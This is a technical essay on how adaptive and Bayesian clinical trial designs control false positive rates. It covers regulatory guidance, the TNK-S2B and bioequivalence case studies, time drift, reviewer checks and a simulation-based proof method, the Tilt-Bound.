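Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, object to the calculation because it holds the borrowed data fixed while varying the true control average freely, even though the model assumes that the borrowed patients share that average. They argue that anyone who doubts the assumption should change the model, for example by giving the old controls their own average and a prior for how far it may differ. That is probably a better analysis, but the table above is still relevant because a regulator needs to know what happens if the sponsor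 has underestimated the difference.

### Other errors to control

Instead of the maximum false positive rate, a trial can control the average rate over a prior. In the example with borrowed controls, if the uncertainty about today's control average is exactly what the 10 earlier patients imply, the false positive rate averages exactly 2.5%. Lower rates when the groups match offset higher ones when they don't. A sponsor can offer this average as a guarantee, but it depends on the prior being right about how much patients and care have changed.

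Another alternative is the probability that a declared success is false. If a share q of the drugs entering such trials don't work, this is

q × error rate / (q × error rate + (1 − q) × power)

With a 2.5% error rate and 90% power, 2.7% of successes are false if half the drugs are useless, and 20% are false if nine in ten are. If a drug works in adults and has a 95% chance of working in children, a success in the children's trial would be false only 1.2% of the time, even with a 20% error rate. This is the strongest argument for relaxing the limit, since patients and doctors care more about whether an approved drug works than about how often useless drugs pass trials. But agreeing on q is difficult because a company will usually be more optimistic about its drug than the regulator is.

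A third approach weighs the loss from a false approval against the loss from missing a good drug. Calderazzo and colleagues show that, for a simple test without borrowing, the best false-approval rate is the loss from missing a good drug divided by the sum of the two losses. A limit of 2.5% thus treats a false approval as 39 times as bad as a missed drug. For a fatal disease with no treatment, a ratio of 9 might be more reasonable, which would give a limit of 10%.

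### What FDA and ICH accept

The FDA announced its draft on Bayesian methods on 12 January 2026 and asked for comments within 60 days. Friede and Röver called it a draft in October 2026, and it was probably still one in early December.

If a sponsor uses Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design without outside data, FDA considers it appropriate to calibrate the design to a familywise error rate of 2.5%. If the prior contains outside data, the sponsor and FDA may agree not to calibrate. They can then choose the threshold by deciding what probability of no benefit is acceptable, or by weighing the losses from each kind of error.

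The sponsor then reports different operating characteristics, including Bayesian power (the probability of success averaged over a prior) and the share of simulated successes in which the drug really worked. FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which is used in the final analysis, from design priors, which generate the true effects in the simulations. The sponsor should try several design priors, including pessimistic ones, because simulating only from the analysis prior would test the design only under the assumption that this prior is correct.

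FDA also wants the sponsor to search systematically for all relevant evidence, favourable or not, and to discount whatever is less relevant. Without discounting, a paediatric trial may be pointless, because the adult results alone would usually meet the success criterion before any child enrolled. The sponsor should also report the prior's effective sample size, which is the number of patients whose data would provide as much information as the prior.

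ICH is more guarded in its draft of E20. It accepts Bayesian rules for adapting a trial, such as stopping for futility when eventual success looks unlikely, but expects the usual control of the type I error. If a trial would borrow outside data, ICH asks why a fully powered trial without them isn't feasible. It also asks for simulations with different amounts of conflict between the outside and new data, a maximum amount of borrowing, the circumstances in which the trial would borrow nothing, and an analysis without borrowing.

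ICH says such designs should control the chances of a false positive conclusion, but it gives no figure and doesn't say whether controlling the average chance would be enough. Berry Consultants (2025) warned in its comments that readers could take this to mean a 2.5% limit for the new trial alone. A sponsor planning one trial for several regions can't safely assume that an agreement with FDA will satisfy the other regions' regulators.

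### Should regulators relax the limit?

The case for relaxing type I error control is clearest when there are few patients. FDA's example of an approved product is Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool and approved in 2022 to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infection. Its phase 3 trial compared it with placebo, and the primary analysis formally included data from a placebo-controlled phase 2 trial. FDA's account doesn't include a type I error rate for the analysis, so the approval is better evidence that FDA accepts borrowing data from earlier trials than that it accepts any particular error rate.

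Berry Consultants compares borrowing to starting a trial with some patients already in it. If those patients did well, the trial starts closer to success and should be more likely to succeed even if the new patients get no benefit. A threshold strict enough to cancel this increase would defeat the purpose of borrowing.

The comparison leaves out that companies usually run a phase 3 trial because phase 2 went well, and some phase 2 trials go well by luck. Suppose a company continues only if phase 2 gives a Z above 1.28, which happens for 10% of useless drugs. Phase 3 has twice as many patients, and the final test pools the data from both trials and requires a Z above 1.96. About 13% of the useless drugs that reach phase 3 then succeed, compared with 2.5% if the test used only the phase 3 data. Discounting the phase 2 data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

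The TIGRIS trial of PMX, a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis, relaxes the limit on type I error to gain power. Its planned analysis borrows from an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, with a prior that favours the treatment. *Bayesian methods* acknowledges that, with a 95% threshold, the trial has more than a 5% chance of finding a benefit if PMX does nothing. It adds that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power, so the prior would have no advantage if controlling the type I error were the main concern.

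Relaxing the limit seems reasonable when an adequate trial without borrowing isn't feasible and the earlier data come from randomised comparisons in similar patients. Even then, the sponsor should show how high the false positive rate gets if the earlier and new patients differ, and the regulator should agree on a cap in advance. For a common disease, the regulator seems to have little reason to accept the extra risk, because the sponsor could enrol more patients instead.

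### When the trial chooses its own hypothesis

In the pooled example, 1.3% of useless drugs entering phase 2 end in a false success, which is well within the limit. Among the useless drugs that reach phase 3, the rate is 13%. *On marginal and conditional error in adaptive clinical trials* (Gao, Ye and Zhao, 2026) shows that the same gap can appear within a single adaptive trial without any borrowing. Gao, Ye and Zhao wrote the paper with extensive help from an AI model.

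The marginal error rate is the usual familywise error rate, averaged over every selection the trial might have made. The selection-conditional error rate is the error rate among trials that selected the same treatments, and is unrelated to the conditional error principle. Controlling the selection-conditional rate for every possible selection also controls the marginal rate, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a trial that makes one selection 99% of the time with a 4% error rate, and another 1% of the time with a 50% error rate, has a marginal rate of only about 4.5%.

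Their main example has five treatments and a control, with 100 patients in each group. One treatment improves the outcome by a quarter of a standard deviation, three have no effect, and one is very slightly harmful. The treatment that performs best in the first stage goes on to a second stage, where 100 new patients receive it and another 100 serve as controls. The final test is one-sided at the 5% significance level.

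| Test | Marginal error rate | Error rate when a useless treatment was selected | Power when the effective treatment was selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed combination test | 1.0% | 9.4% | 68% |
| Second-stage patients only | 0.5% | 4.9% | 55% |
| Selective test | 0.5% | 4.9% | 71% |

The trial selects one of the three useless treatments only 9% of the time. A useless treatment has to outperform one that works to be selected, so its results up to that point have usually been greatly inflated by chance, and the combination test counts those results as evidence.

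The selective test corrects for this. Let W be the selected treatment's result from both stages combined, and L the lowest W with which it would still have been selected, given the rest of the first-stage data. The p-value is

(1 − Φ(W)) / (1 − Φ(L))

Suppose W is 2.2. If the treatment won easily and L is −1, the p-value is 0.017. If it barely won and L is 1, the p-value is 0.088, and the trial fails.

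The evidence for the selective test's higher power is weaker than the evidence for its error control. Zhao (2026) discloses in *Supplementary information* that an earlier version used an effect size of 0.25 because, among the values tried, it gave the selective test its largest advantage over the combination test. The final version returned to that value. The advantage is larger when two treatments continue instead of one, at 66% against 58%, but that comparison uses the same effect size.

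Gao and colleagues think the selection-conditional rate is often the more relevant one, because the regulator has to decide about the treatment the trial selected. They note that neither FDA's 2019 guidance nor ICH's draft covers it, and present their view as a position for debate.

A regulator could reasonably prefer to control the marginal rate, since this limits how many trials end in a false claim. In this example, only one in a hundred does. The selection-conditional rate also isn't the probability that the selected treatment is useless. With the combination test, the error rate is 9.4%, but only about 1.6% of the successes in the example are false because the trial usually selects the treatment that works. If none of the five treatments worked, every success would be false whichever test the sponsor used.

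The selective test also needs an exact selection rule, because L depends on which results would have led to the same choice. If a committee drops the leading dose because of an unexpected safety problem, L cannot be calculated unless the rule already covered such problems. The combination test would still control the marginal rate. The test that uses only second-stage patients controls both rates whatever the committee's reasons, but in this example its power is 13 percentage points lower than the combination test's.

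## How a simulated error rate can be wrong

Even with plenty of runs and no coding mistakes, a simulation only gives the false positive rate of an imaginary trial. The real trial's rate can be higher for four reasons:

- Unchecked parameter values: the sponsor simulated some points of the null region, and the rate is higher at others. This shows as soon as someone simulates the missing points.
- A wrong model of patients or time: the code may assume, for example, that the response rate stays the same for three years. More runs can't reveal this, but the trial's own data might, if control patients who enrolled late did better than those who enrolled early.
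- A different rule: the committee does something the code never did, such as continuing after a result that should have stopped the trial. This shows when someone compares the committee's minutes with the plan.
- Selective reporting: the sponsor ran scenarios with bad results and left them out. The report may look perfect, so this usually shows only in a full log of the runs or when a reviewer picks new scenarios.

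### The tenecteplase trial

TNK-S2B was a stroke trial that compared tenecteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, with the standard one, alteplase. Its planners hoped that tenecteplase would cause fewer brain bleeds. Levin, Thompson and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical aspects of the TNK-S2B trial of tenecteplase versus alteplase*, describe a design that ran phase II and phase III as one trial:

1. Patients joined one of four arms within three hours of a stroke: three doses of tenecteplase (0.10, 0.25 and 0.40 mg/kg) or alteplase. Each tenecteplase patient earned the dose 2 points for a major improvement within 24 hours, 0 for a brain bleed with symptoms and 1 for neither. The trial dropped a dose once it was 6 points behind the leader.
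2. When the chosen dose and alteplase had 100 to 150 patients each, the trial compared their disability after three months. If tenecteplase had caused at least two fewer bleeds, it could continue as long as its share of poor outcomes was no higher than alteplase's. If the numbers of bleeds were within one of each other, its share of poor outcomes had to be at least 8 percentage points lower. If it had caused two or more extra bleeds, the trial would stop.
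3. Phase III then continued to 1,908 patients, including those from phase II who had received the chosen dose or alteplase. It tested two outcomes, the share of patients who did well and the share who did poorly. Each test used a two-sided level of 0.1% at four interim analyses and 2.5% at the end.

Reusing the phase II patients saves time but can raise the false positive rate, because the chosen dose may have looked best by chance. No formula covered the whole design, so the planners simulated 1,000 null scenarios with 40,000 trials each. In these scenarios, the 24-hour results could differ between the arms, but the three-month results were equally good in every arm. The overall false positive rate averaged 1.8% and ranged from 0.24% to 3.8%, below the 5% limit.

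According to Levin and colleagues, regulatory reviewers asked whether a trial that starts with three doses needs a correction for multiple testing and selection. The planners replied that only the chosen dose is ever tested against alteplase, and that the simulations already included the effect of choosing it. This is a fair answer for the scenarios they simulated, but they simulated none in which one dose works and the trial picks another that doesn't.

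The reviewers also worried that the trial might continue into phase III when the futility rule required it to stop. The planners replied that these were rules and not guidelines, and that no design can guarantee its error rate if people violate the protocol. But the low simulated rate depended heavily on the futility rule. If both drugs cause bleeds in 6% of patients and 40% of patients do poorly, a rough calculation suggests that the rule would stop about three quarters of the trials in which tenecteplase is no better. The planners also ran a simpler simulation without the futility rule, but it left out the interim analyses too. Neither simulation therefore covered the case the reviewers feared, in which a committee keeps the interim analyses but ignores the futility rule. Adding up the significance levels of all the tests gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the error rate in that case, before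 any effect of choosing the dose. The true rate may well have been below 5%, since the tests overlap, and one more simulation would have shown whether it was.

Finally, one reviewer doubted that any number of simulations could show adequate control of the error rate. The planners replied that FDA's draft guidance at the time recognised simulation, and that their scenarios covered a wide range. The 1,000 scenarios were less varied than they might appear, because they combined only ten sets of 24-hour results with ten sets of three-month results, and linked each pair in ten ways. Error rates varied sixteenfold across the scenarios, so it would have been worth searching around the worst one for a higher rate.

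The totals also combine errors in both directions. About 73% of the errors favoured tenecteplase, as you'd expect when the trial picks the dose that looks best partly by chance. If the same share applied in the worst scenario, the trial would wrongly favour tenecteplase about 2.8% of the time, slightly above the usual one-sided limit of 2.5%. The real figure is probably lower, because the overall average equals the sum of the averages for the two outcomes, which suggests that trials with errors on both outcomes were counted twice.

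The dispute was never settled. The trial stopped in 2008 because of slow enrolment, after 112 patients at 8 centres in two years, and regulators had not yet agreed to let phase II patients count in phase III. *Using Tenecteplase for Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports that 41.9% of patients on alteplase had a good outcome at three months, compared with 45.2% on the lowest dose of tenecteplase and 48.4% on the middle dose. These percentages match 13, 14 and 15 patients out of 31, so they are very weak evidence about which drug is better. Tenecteplase has since won US approval for stroke. *Tenecteplase in acute ischemic stroke*, a meta-analysis, gives 0.25 mg/kg as the best dose and advises against 0.40 mg/kg because of bleeding.

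### Two-stage bioequivalence studies

A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. In the usual crossover study, volunteers take both products at different times. The study succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of average exposures lies between 80% and 125%. The null hypothesis is that the true ratio lies outside this range, so a false positive means accepting a generic that isn't equivalent. The probability of a false positive must not exceed 5%.

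The main nuisance parameter is how much exposure varies within one person, expressed as a coefficient of variation (CV). A two-stage study estimates the CV from the first group of volunteers and uses it to decide how many more to enrol. In 2008, Potvin and colleagues published several such designs and validated them by simulation on a grid, varying the CV in steps of 10 percentage points and the size of the first stage in steps of 12 volunteers. They wanted sponsors to be able to use the designs without doing their own validation.

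Potvin and colleagues' method B tests at 2.94% in each stage instead of 5%. Their method C can use the full 5% in the first stage if the study already has enough power. According to the forum post *Type 1” slightly higher power than “Type 2*, they recommended method C because it has more power in small studies, for example 90.9% compared with 88.0% for method B with 24 volunteers and a CV of 20%.

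Ten years later, Maurer, Jones and Chen argued in *Controlling the type I error rate in two‐stage sequential adaptive designs* (2018) that none of these methods formally controls the error rate. They showed a rate above 5% when the study planned for a ratio of 0.85 and 90% power, whereas Potvin and colleagues had assumed 0.95 and 80%. Helmut Schütz, a consultant who designs bioequivalence studies, recalculated the rates in a 2024 forum post, *A rant*. All the figures are for 36 volunteers in the first stage and a CV of 40%.

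| Design | Planned ratio and power | First-stage test level | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method B as published | 0.95, 80% | 2.94% | 4.87% |
| Method B with new planning values | 0.85, 90% | 2.94% | 5.52% |
| Same type of design, recalibrated | 0.85, 90% | 2.62% | 4.89% |
| Maurer and colleagues' combination test | 0.85, 90% | 2.63% | 4.53% |

The rate goes up because planning for a ratio of 0.85 and 90% power requires a much larger second stage. The first-stage data then make up only a small part of the final analysis, so the two tests overlap less and a bad generic is more likely to pass at least one of them. The excess is small, about five extra false positives per 1,000 studies of products right at the edge of equivalence. Schütz correctly objects that Maurer and colleagues used method B outside the conditions for which it was validated. For the same reason, a sponsor who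 changes the planned ratio or the power can no longer rely on the published simulations. Schütz agrees, and says anyone who wants a different design has to run new simulations.

Regulators disagree about whether simulations are enough even under the published conditions. The United States and Canada have accepted method C, according to *The bioequivalence study design recommendations for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (Freitas Fernandes, van Oudtshoorn and colleagues, 2024), a survey by regulators from many countries. The European Union doesn't consider the simulations sufficient, and the survey argues that nobody can guarantee control of the error rate without exploring every possible scenario. Between 1996 and 2020, the FDA received 14 applications for generics that used two-stage designs in their studies and found 10 acceptable, according to slides that Schütz summarises in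 *Simulations highly recommended* (2024).

European practice has been less uniform than the survey suggests. According to slides from Schütz's firm, BEBAC (2016), the German regulator accepted a protocol with method C in 2009 and the finished study in 2011, and about ten more followed. Other European assessors have written to Schütz that Potvin and colleagues' grid was too coarse. In two cases, they asked for the error rate at the study's observed CV and sample size.

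The complaint about the grid has some basis. In *Tough job*, Schütz (2012) used a finer grid and found that Method B's error rate is highest along a narrow diagonal band, from 12–21 volunteers with a CV of 26% to 44–50 volunteers with a CV of roughly 48–60%. A grid with steps of 12 volunteers and 10 percentage points of CV has few points in this band. When the CV is very low, the rate falls to about the adjusted level because almost every study ends after the first stage. But Schütz has since filled in the gaps, and asks whether regulators expect a sudden spike at the one point a study happens to hit. Such a spike seems very unlikely, because the error rate changes smoothly with the CV.

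For crossover studies, the European position is reasonable, because sponsors can use Maurer and colleagues' combination test and don't have to argue about grids. The position is harder to defend for parallel-group studies, in which each person takes only one product. The variance may differ between the two groups, and Schütz knows of no method for this case that comes with a proof. He calibrated one such design by simulation for 124 to 250 people in the first stage, with the variance in one group up to four times that in the other. The highest simulated error rate was 4.987%, which is 0.013 percentage points below 5%, but even a million runs would leave a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points.

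The rules may converge. In May 2026, FDA finalised its guidance on bioequivalence statistics, which includes a part on adaptive designs (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence*). ICH is also working on a guideline that will cover adaptive bioequivalence studies.

### Drift over time

Patients who enrol in the last year of a trial often differ from those who enrolled in the first, but most simulations assume that they are similar. In BATTLE-1, a lung cancer trial that enrolled patients from 2006 to 2009, more smokers joined in the later part. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) cites a 1987 review that found moderate time trends to be common in large cancer trials.

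Drift does little harm with equal randomisation, but response-adaptive randomisation gives the arms different mixes of early and late patients. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good, and with either one, 45% of the first 100 patients recover and 58.5% of the next 100 do. The first 100 are split equally between the treatments. A happens to be ahead, so 90 of the next 100 get it. On average, A will then show a recovery rate of 53.7% and B only 47.3%, just because a larger share of A's patients came late.

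Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017) simulated this in *Response adaptive designs for binary responses*, using a trial with 200 patients in ten blocks. Patients with a certain biomarker had a 60% chance of success and the others 30%, whichever treatment they received. The table shows the false positive rate for two arms as the share of patients with the biomarker changed. The limit was 5%. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated trials.

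| Allocation rule | Stays at 50% | Rises from 50% to 72.5% | Rises from 50% to 95% | Falls from 80% to 60%, then recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Rule that minimises failures for a given power | 6.8% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 7.3% | 9.1% | 12.2% | 7.3% |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 5.0% | 8.6% | 14.7% | 4.7% |

Thompson sampling assigns patients to each arm according to the probability that it is the best. The Gittins rule also accounts for future patients and shifts allocation even more strongly. Both are designed to give as many patients as possible the better treatment, which is why drift affects them most. Villar and colleagues conclude that drift is a serious concern only if it changes the success rate by more than a quarter. This threshold seems too high, because the Gittins rule already has an error rate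 of 8.6% in the second column, where the success rate rises by only 15%, from 45% to about 52%.

A randomisation test corrects the problem even if nobody knows the trend. It keeps every patient's outcome and place in the enrolment order, reruns the allocation rule many times, and calculates the difference between the arms each time. If the treatments are equally good, each patient would have had the same outcome in either arm, so the real result should look like a typical rerun. The trial succeeds only if the real difference is more extreme than nearly all the rerun differences. In Villar and colleagues' simulations, the error rate stayed below 5% even when the success rate rose by 24 percentage points during the trial. *Quantifying efficiency gains of innovative designs of two-arm vaccine trials for COVID-19* (2021) also found that a test of this kind corrected the problem for Thompson sampling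 when infections declined during a vaccine trial.

The correction greatly reduces power. In a trial with 150 patients and success rates of 30% and 70%, the Gittins rule had 81% power with an ordinary test and 61% with the randomisation test. Equal randomisation had 99% power, but the Gittins rule gave about 22 more patients a successful outcome.

With several arms, it is better to guarantee the control arm its equal share of patients. A version of the Gittins rule that did this had an error rate of 4.8% under the strongest drift. In a smaller trial with three arms, it had 88% power, compared with 82% for equal randomisation. A sponsor can also include the trend in the statistical model, but this works only if the model has the right shape or the trial recorded the characteristic that changed. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) notes that drift can affect other adaptive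 trials too, so a sponsor should still run this check when the allocation is fixed.

### When the committee overrides the rule

A simulated error rate holds only if the data monitoring committee follows the simulated rule. However, Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reports that FDA's 2019 guidance allows the committee to depart from the plan.

A trial might stop for futility at halfway if Z₁ is below 1. This rule removes 84% of useless drugs, so the sponsor can lower the final threshold from 1.96 to 1.85 and still have a false positive rate of 2.5%. If the committee always ignores the rule, the rate rises to 3.2%. If it ignores the rule only occasionally, the rate is between 2.5% and 3.2%. Ignoring a milder rule, which stops the trial only if Z₁ is below zero, adds only about 0.03 percentage points, because a drug that is behind at halfway rarely succeeds anyway.

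Choosing a different dose can affect the error rate more. In the example trial in *Flexible selection of a single treatment incorporating short‐term endpoint information*, the committee may continue with any dose for any reason, so the final test needs a critical value of 2.25.

Even a method with proven error control may depend on the committee not reversing some decisions. *Properties of a confirmatory two-stage adaptive procedure for assessing average bioequivalence* (Østerdal, Raymond and Pipper, 2022) uses combination tests to check separately that a product's exposure is neither too low nor too high. Investigators may drop one of these tests for futility and continue with the other. They can't resume the dropped test, even if new data look favourable, because the method's error control depends on it staying dropped.

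Levin and colleagues mention a suggestion that sponsors send regulators the interim results as they occur, so regulators can see whether the committee follows the rule. This would expose an override quickly, but more people would know how the drug is doing. It seems safer to simulate the likely overrides before the trial, and to make the futility rule non-binding where the loss of power is acceptable.

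### Selective reporting

A sponsor can mislead by reporting real results selectively. In Villar and colleagues' table, the Gittins rule has an error rate of 4.7% when the patient mix worsens and then recovers. A sponsor who reported only that column could truthfully claim to have tested the design under drift and found no problem.

Reporting the average error rate across scenarios can also mislead, because the limit applies to the maximum. In the tenecteplase simulations, the average was less than half the maximum. Drawing scenarios at random, as the tenecteplase planners did, makes it harder to pick favourable ones, though a sponsor could still draw several sets and report the best. The surest protection is for the sponsor and regulator to agree on the scenarios before the simulations are run.

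### Tests for a reviewer

For unchecked parameter values:

- Start at the highest reported rate and change one parameter at a time, in both directions, until the rate stops rising. Then simulate a few points between those on the sponsor's grid.
- Change the planning assumptions, such as the expected effect and target power. For two-stage bioequivalence designs, CRAN's *Power2Stage* (2021), a free R package, calculates the error rate by simulation.

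For a wrong model of patients or time:

- Add a steady rise and a steady fall in outcomes, at least as large as any in earlier trials of the disease. Run equal randomisation under the same trend for comparison.
- Let one arm vary more than the other, and put all the expected dropouts in one arm. Schütz recommends both for parallel-group bioequivalence studies, with a stricter test level if the rate goes over the limit.
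- After the trial, compare control patients' outcomes by enrolment period. If allocation was adaptive, run a randomisation test and see whether the conclusion survives.

For a different rule:

- Switch off each stopping rule in turn and leave everything else in place. Then make the trial continue with the second-best dose and move the interim analyses earlier and later.
- Simulate the worst possible committee. At each interim analysis, work out which permitted decision gives a useless drug the best chance of success, and assume the committee makes it. If the rate stays within the limit in every null scenario, departures of this kind can't break the design there.
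- After the trial, apply the planned rule to the real interim data and check each decision against the minutes.

For selective reporting:

- Ask for a log of every scenario and every version of the design that the sponsor simulated, including the discarded ones.
- Choose ten new null scenarios without telling the sponsor in advance, and run the submitted code on them. If several of the rates are clearly higher than the highest one in the report, ask how the sponsor chose its scenarios.

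## Turning simulations into a proof over a range of parameter values

A reviewer who simulates ten extra null scenarios checks the Type I error rate at only ten more parameter values. *A Rigorous Framework for Automated Design Assessment and Type I Error Control* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2022) shows a curve that passes through the simulated error rates at two grid points and rises above the limit between them. The simulations alone can't rule out such a curve.

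Continuous Simulation Extension (CSE) uses simulated error rates at grid points to prove a limit on the error rate for every parameter value between them. Michael Sklar introduced the idea in his 2021 thesis, *Adaptive Experiments and a Rigorous Framework for Type I Error Verification* (Sklar, 2022), and later improved it with James Yang and Ben Thompson. Their latest version appears in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2024).

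CSE works because error rates change gradually with the parameters. If every patient's expected outcome rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the data that the trial is likely to produce become only slightly more or less probable. The probability of a false positive therefore can't change much either, however complicated the design. If the study has a maximum size and the outcomes follow the assumed model, this also rules out the sudden spike in the error rate that Schütz thought very unlikely in two-stage bioequivalence studies.

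### From grid points to tiles

To check a finished design, the sponsor goes through four steps:

1. Divide the null region into small boxes, called tiles, and choose a point in each, usually the centre.
2. Simulate the trial many times at each point and count the false positives.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate at each point. Yang and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson limit, which is valid for any number of runs.
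4. Calculate how high the rate could be anywhere else in the tile, given the limit at its point.

For example, 2,000 false positives in 100,000 runs give an estimate of 2% and a 95% upper confidence bound of about 2.07%. If step 4 raises this bound to 2.38%, the whole tile is within a limit of 2.5%. The design passes if every tile is within the limit.

In a trial of several drugs, a tile must not cross the border between parameter values where drug A is effective and those where it isn't. Declaring drug A effective is a false positive on only one side of that border, so the familywise error rate can jump there. Handling the two sides separately covers every combination of effective and ineffective drugs, as strong control requires.

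### Deriving the bound

Step 4 needs outcomes from an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal, binomial, Poisson and exponential. If θ is the unknown parameter and x is the trial's data, the probability of x has the form

h(x) exp(θ·T(x) − A(θ))

Here T(x) is a summary of the data, such as the total of the outcomes, and h(x) doesn't depend on θ. The log-partition function, A(θ), makes the probabilities add up to one. For a binary outcome, such as response or no response, θ is the log odds of a response, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a response.

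Let F be 1 if the data lead to a false positive and 0 if they don't. The error rate f(θ) is then the average of F over data generated with parameter θ, written E[F]. To get the rate at a nearby value, θ + v, we can keep the data from θ and reweight them by the ratio of the two probabilities:

f(θ + v) = E[F × exp(v·T − A(θ + v) + A(θ))]

Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any q above 1, with 1/p = 1 − 1/q, and any G that is never negative,

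E[F × G] ≤ E[F^p]^(1/p) × E[G^q]^(1/q)

Take G to be the reweighting factor. Since F is always 0 or 1, F^p is just F, and the first part becomes f(θ)^(1−1/q). For the second part we need the average of exp(qv·T), which is exp(A(θ + qv) − A(θ)), because the probabilities at θ + qv must also add up to one. Putting these together gives what Yang and colleagues call the Tilt-Bound:

f(θ + v) ≤ f(θ)^(1−1/q) × exp[(A(θ + qv) − A(θ))/q − (A(θ + v) − A(θ))]

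The first factor is the known rate f(θ) raised to a power below 1, so it is larger than f(θ). If q is close to 1, the power is close to 0 and the bound is useless because it is close to 100%. A larger q brings this factor down towards f(θ).

The exponential factor raises the bound to account for moving away from the grid point. It compares the average slope of A over a long step, qv, with its average slope over the short step, v. If A were a straight line, the slopes would be equal and the factor would be 1. Where A curves more, the data contain more information about θ, and an error rate can change faster. The factor grows with q. Since the inequality holds for every q above 1, we can choose the q that gives the lowest bound.

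### Why the adaptation rule doesn't matter

The derivation doesn't depend on how the trial reaches its conclusion from its data. For an adaptive trial, x is a hypothetical complete dataset with the maximum number of patients in every arm. The real trial uses only part of x, and stopping early means ignoring the rest. T and A therefore describe a simple trial of fixed size. Early stopping, dropped arms, changed allocation and Bayesian calculations are all included in F, which only has to be 0 or 1 for each dataset. x can also include any random numbers that the trial uses for allocation.

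The trial must have a maximum size, and its rule can use only outcomes already observed. One drawback is that the bound depends on the maximum size even if the trial nearly always stops early.

### A trial with 100 patients

Suppose a trial has 100 patients and normally distributed outcomes with a variance of 1. Then A(θ) = 50θ², and the bound simplifies to

f(θ)^(1−1/q) × exp(50(q − 1)v²)

Suppose we know the error rate at the grid point is exactly 2%. At a distance of 0.01 standard deviations, q = 5 gives a bound of 4.5% and q = 200 gives 5.5%. The best q is about 28, which gives 2.6%. At half that distance, the best q is about 56, which gives 2.3%.

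With the best q, the bound has a simple form:

exp(−(z − 10v)²/2), where z = √(−2 ln f(θ))

The 10 is the square root of the number of patients. For normal outcomes, we can also calculate the highest rate that any design could have 0.01 standard deviations away. It is 2.54%, and the Tilt-Bound exceeds it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The formula shows how far apart the grid points can be. The bound has to stay within 2.5% up to the edge of the tile.

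| Known rate at the grid point | Distance at which the bound reaches 2.5% (standard deviations) | Points needed to cover one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.032 | 16 |
| 2% | 0.0081 | 62 |
| 2.4% | 0.0015 | 334 |

The grid needs to be fine only where the error rate is close to the limit. A larger trial also needs a finer grid. With four times as many patients, the points have to be twice as close together.

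With 100 patients and response rates near 50%, the 2% row corresponds to tiles about 0.8 percentage points wide. A grid with steps of five percentage points, like the one in FDA's cancer example, would prove control only if the simulated error rates were far below the limit.

Sklar's original version used the slope of the error rate at each grid point, which he estimated from the same simulations, plus a limit on how sharply the rate can curve. Yang and colleagues compared it with the Tilt-Bound on an ordinary z-test. They extended the rate by a quarter of a standard error, to a point where the true rate is 2.5%. The Tilt-Bound gave 2.73%, while their formula for the original version gives about 5.3%, even if the slope is known exactly. The original can be better over very short distances, but estimating the slope usually cancels this advantage.

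### Choosing a threshold that is proven to work

A design with a true error rate of exactly 2.5% will nearly always fail the four-step check, because the upper limits add a margin. CSE therefore has a second use, calibration, which chooses the success threshold to guarantee control of the error rate.

The sponsor first inverts the bound to find the highest rate at each grid point that keeps the whole tile within 2.5%. In the 100-patient example, if a tile extends 0.005 standard deviations either side of its grid point, the rate at that point can be at most 2.18%. The sponsor then sets the threshold so that 2,179 of 100,000 runs succeed. It repeats this for every tile and uses the strictest threshold.

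This works at a single point because we can treat the real trial of a useless drug as one more simulation. Its result is equally likely to have any rank among the 100,001 results, so the chance that it ranks in the top 2,179 is 2,179/100,001, or just under 2.18%. Using a stricter threshold from another tile can only lower this chance.

The last step assumes that a stricter threshold never creates a false positive. This assumption might not hold in a trial with several arms, because an arm that narrowly fails at one analysis could change what happens to the others. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by adjusting only the threshold at the final analysis.

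Taking the strictest of millions of thresholds also selects for simulations that gave a strict threshold by chance, which reduces the trial's power. Using the same random numbers in every tile reduces this loss, and so does running more simulations. A sponsor that runs too few simulations therefore gets a less powerful trial, but the guarantee still holds. This seems a much better incentive than the one created by reading a simulation table leniently, where fewer runs make it easier to pass.

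### What the guarantee means

Neither use of CSE gives certainty about one particular threshold. Checking a fixed design at 99% confidence means that, at any given parameter value, the calculated bound has a 99% probability of being at or above the true rate. This probability applies to each value separately, not to all values at once. Even so, as with StatClaim's rule, a design whose true rate exceeds the limit anywhere in the region has at most a 1% chance of passing.

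Calibration limits the average error rate over all the thresholds that the simulations might have produced. The chosen threshold could still have a rate slightly above the limit, such as 2.52%, if the simulations underestimated the error rate by chance. A regulator who dislikes this could ask for the version in Sklar's thesis, which keeps the chosen threshold's error rate within the limit with a stated probability, such as 99%.

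A sponsor could also run the whole procedure repeatedly and submit the most favourable result. Sklar suggests that the regulator or a third party choose the random seeds once the design is fixed. In a talk to statisticians, *A Rigorous Framework for Trial Design via Simulation* (Sklar, 2021), he also proposed a ledger to record the outcome of every simulation. These precautions take little effort, but with enough runs a sponsor would gain little by cheating. At 99% confidence with 100,000 runs, a design with a true rate of 2.6% at just one grid point would pass less than once in 50,000 attempts.

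### Three demonstrations

| Trial | Unknown rates | Simulated trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two treatments, Thompson sampling, 100 patients | 2 | 13.7 billion | Bound of about 7% at its highest |
| One treatment in four patient groups, 35 patients each | 4 | 7.34 trillion | Bound of up to 60% |
| Three treatments and a control, up to 800 patients | 4 | 960 billion | Threshold set to guarantee 2.5% |

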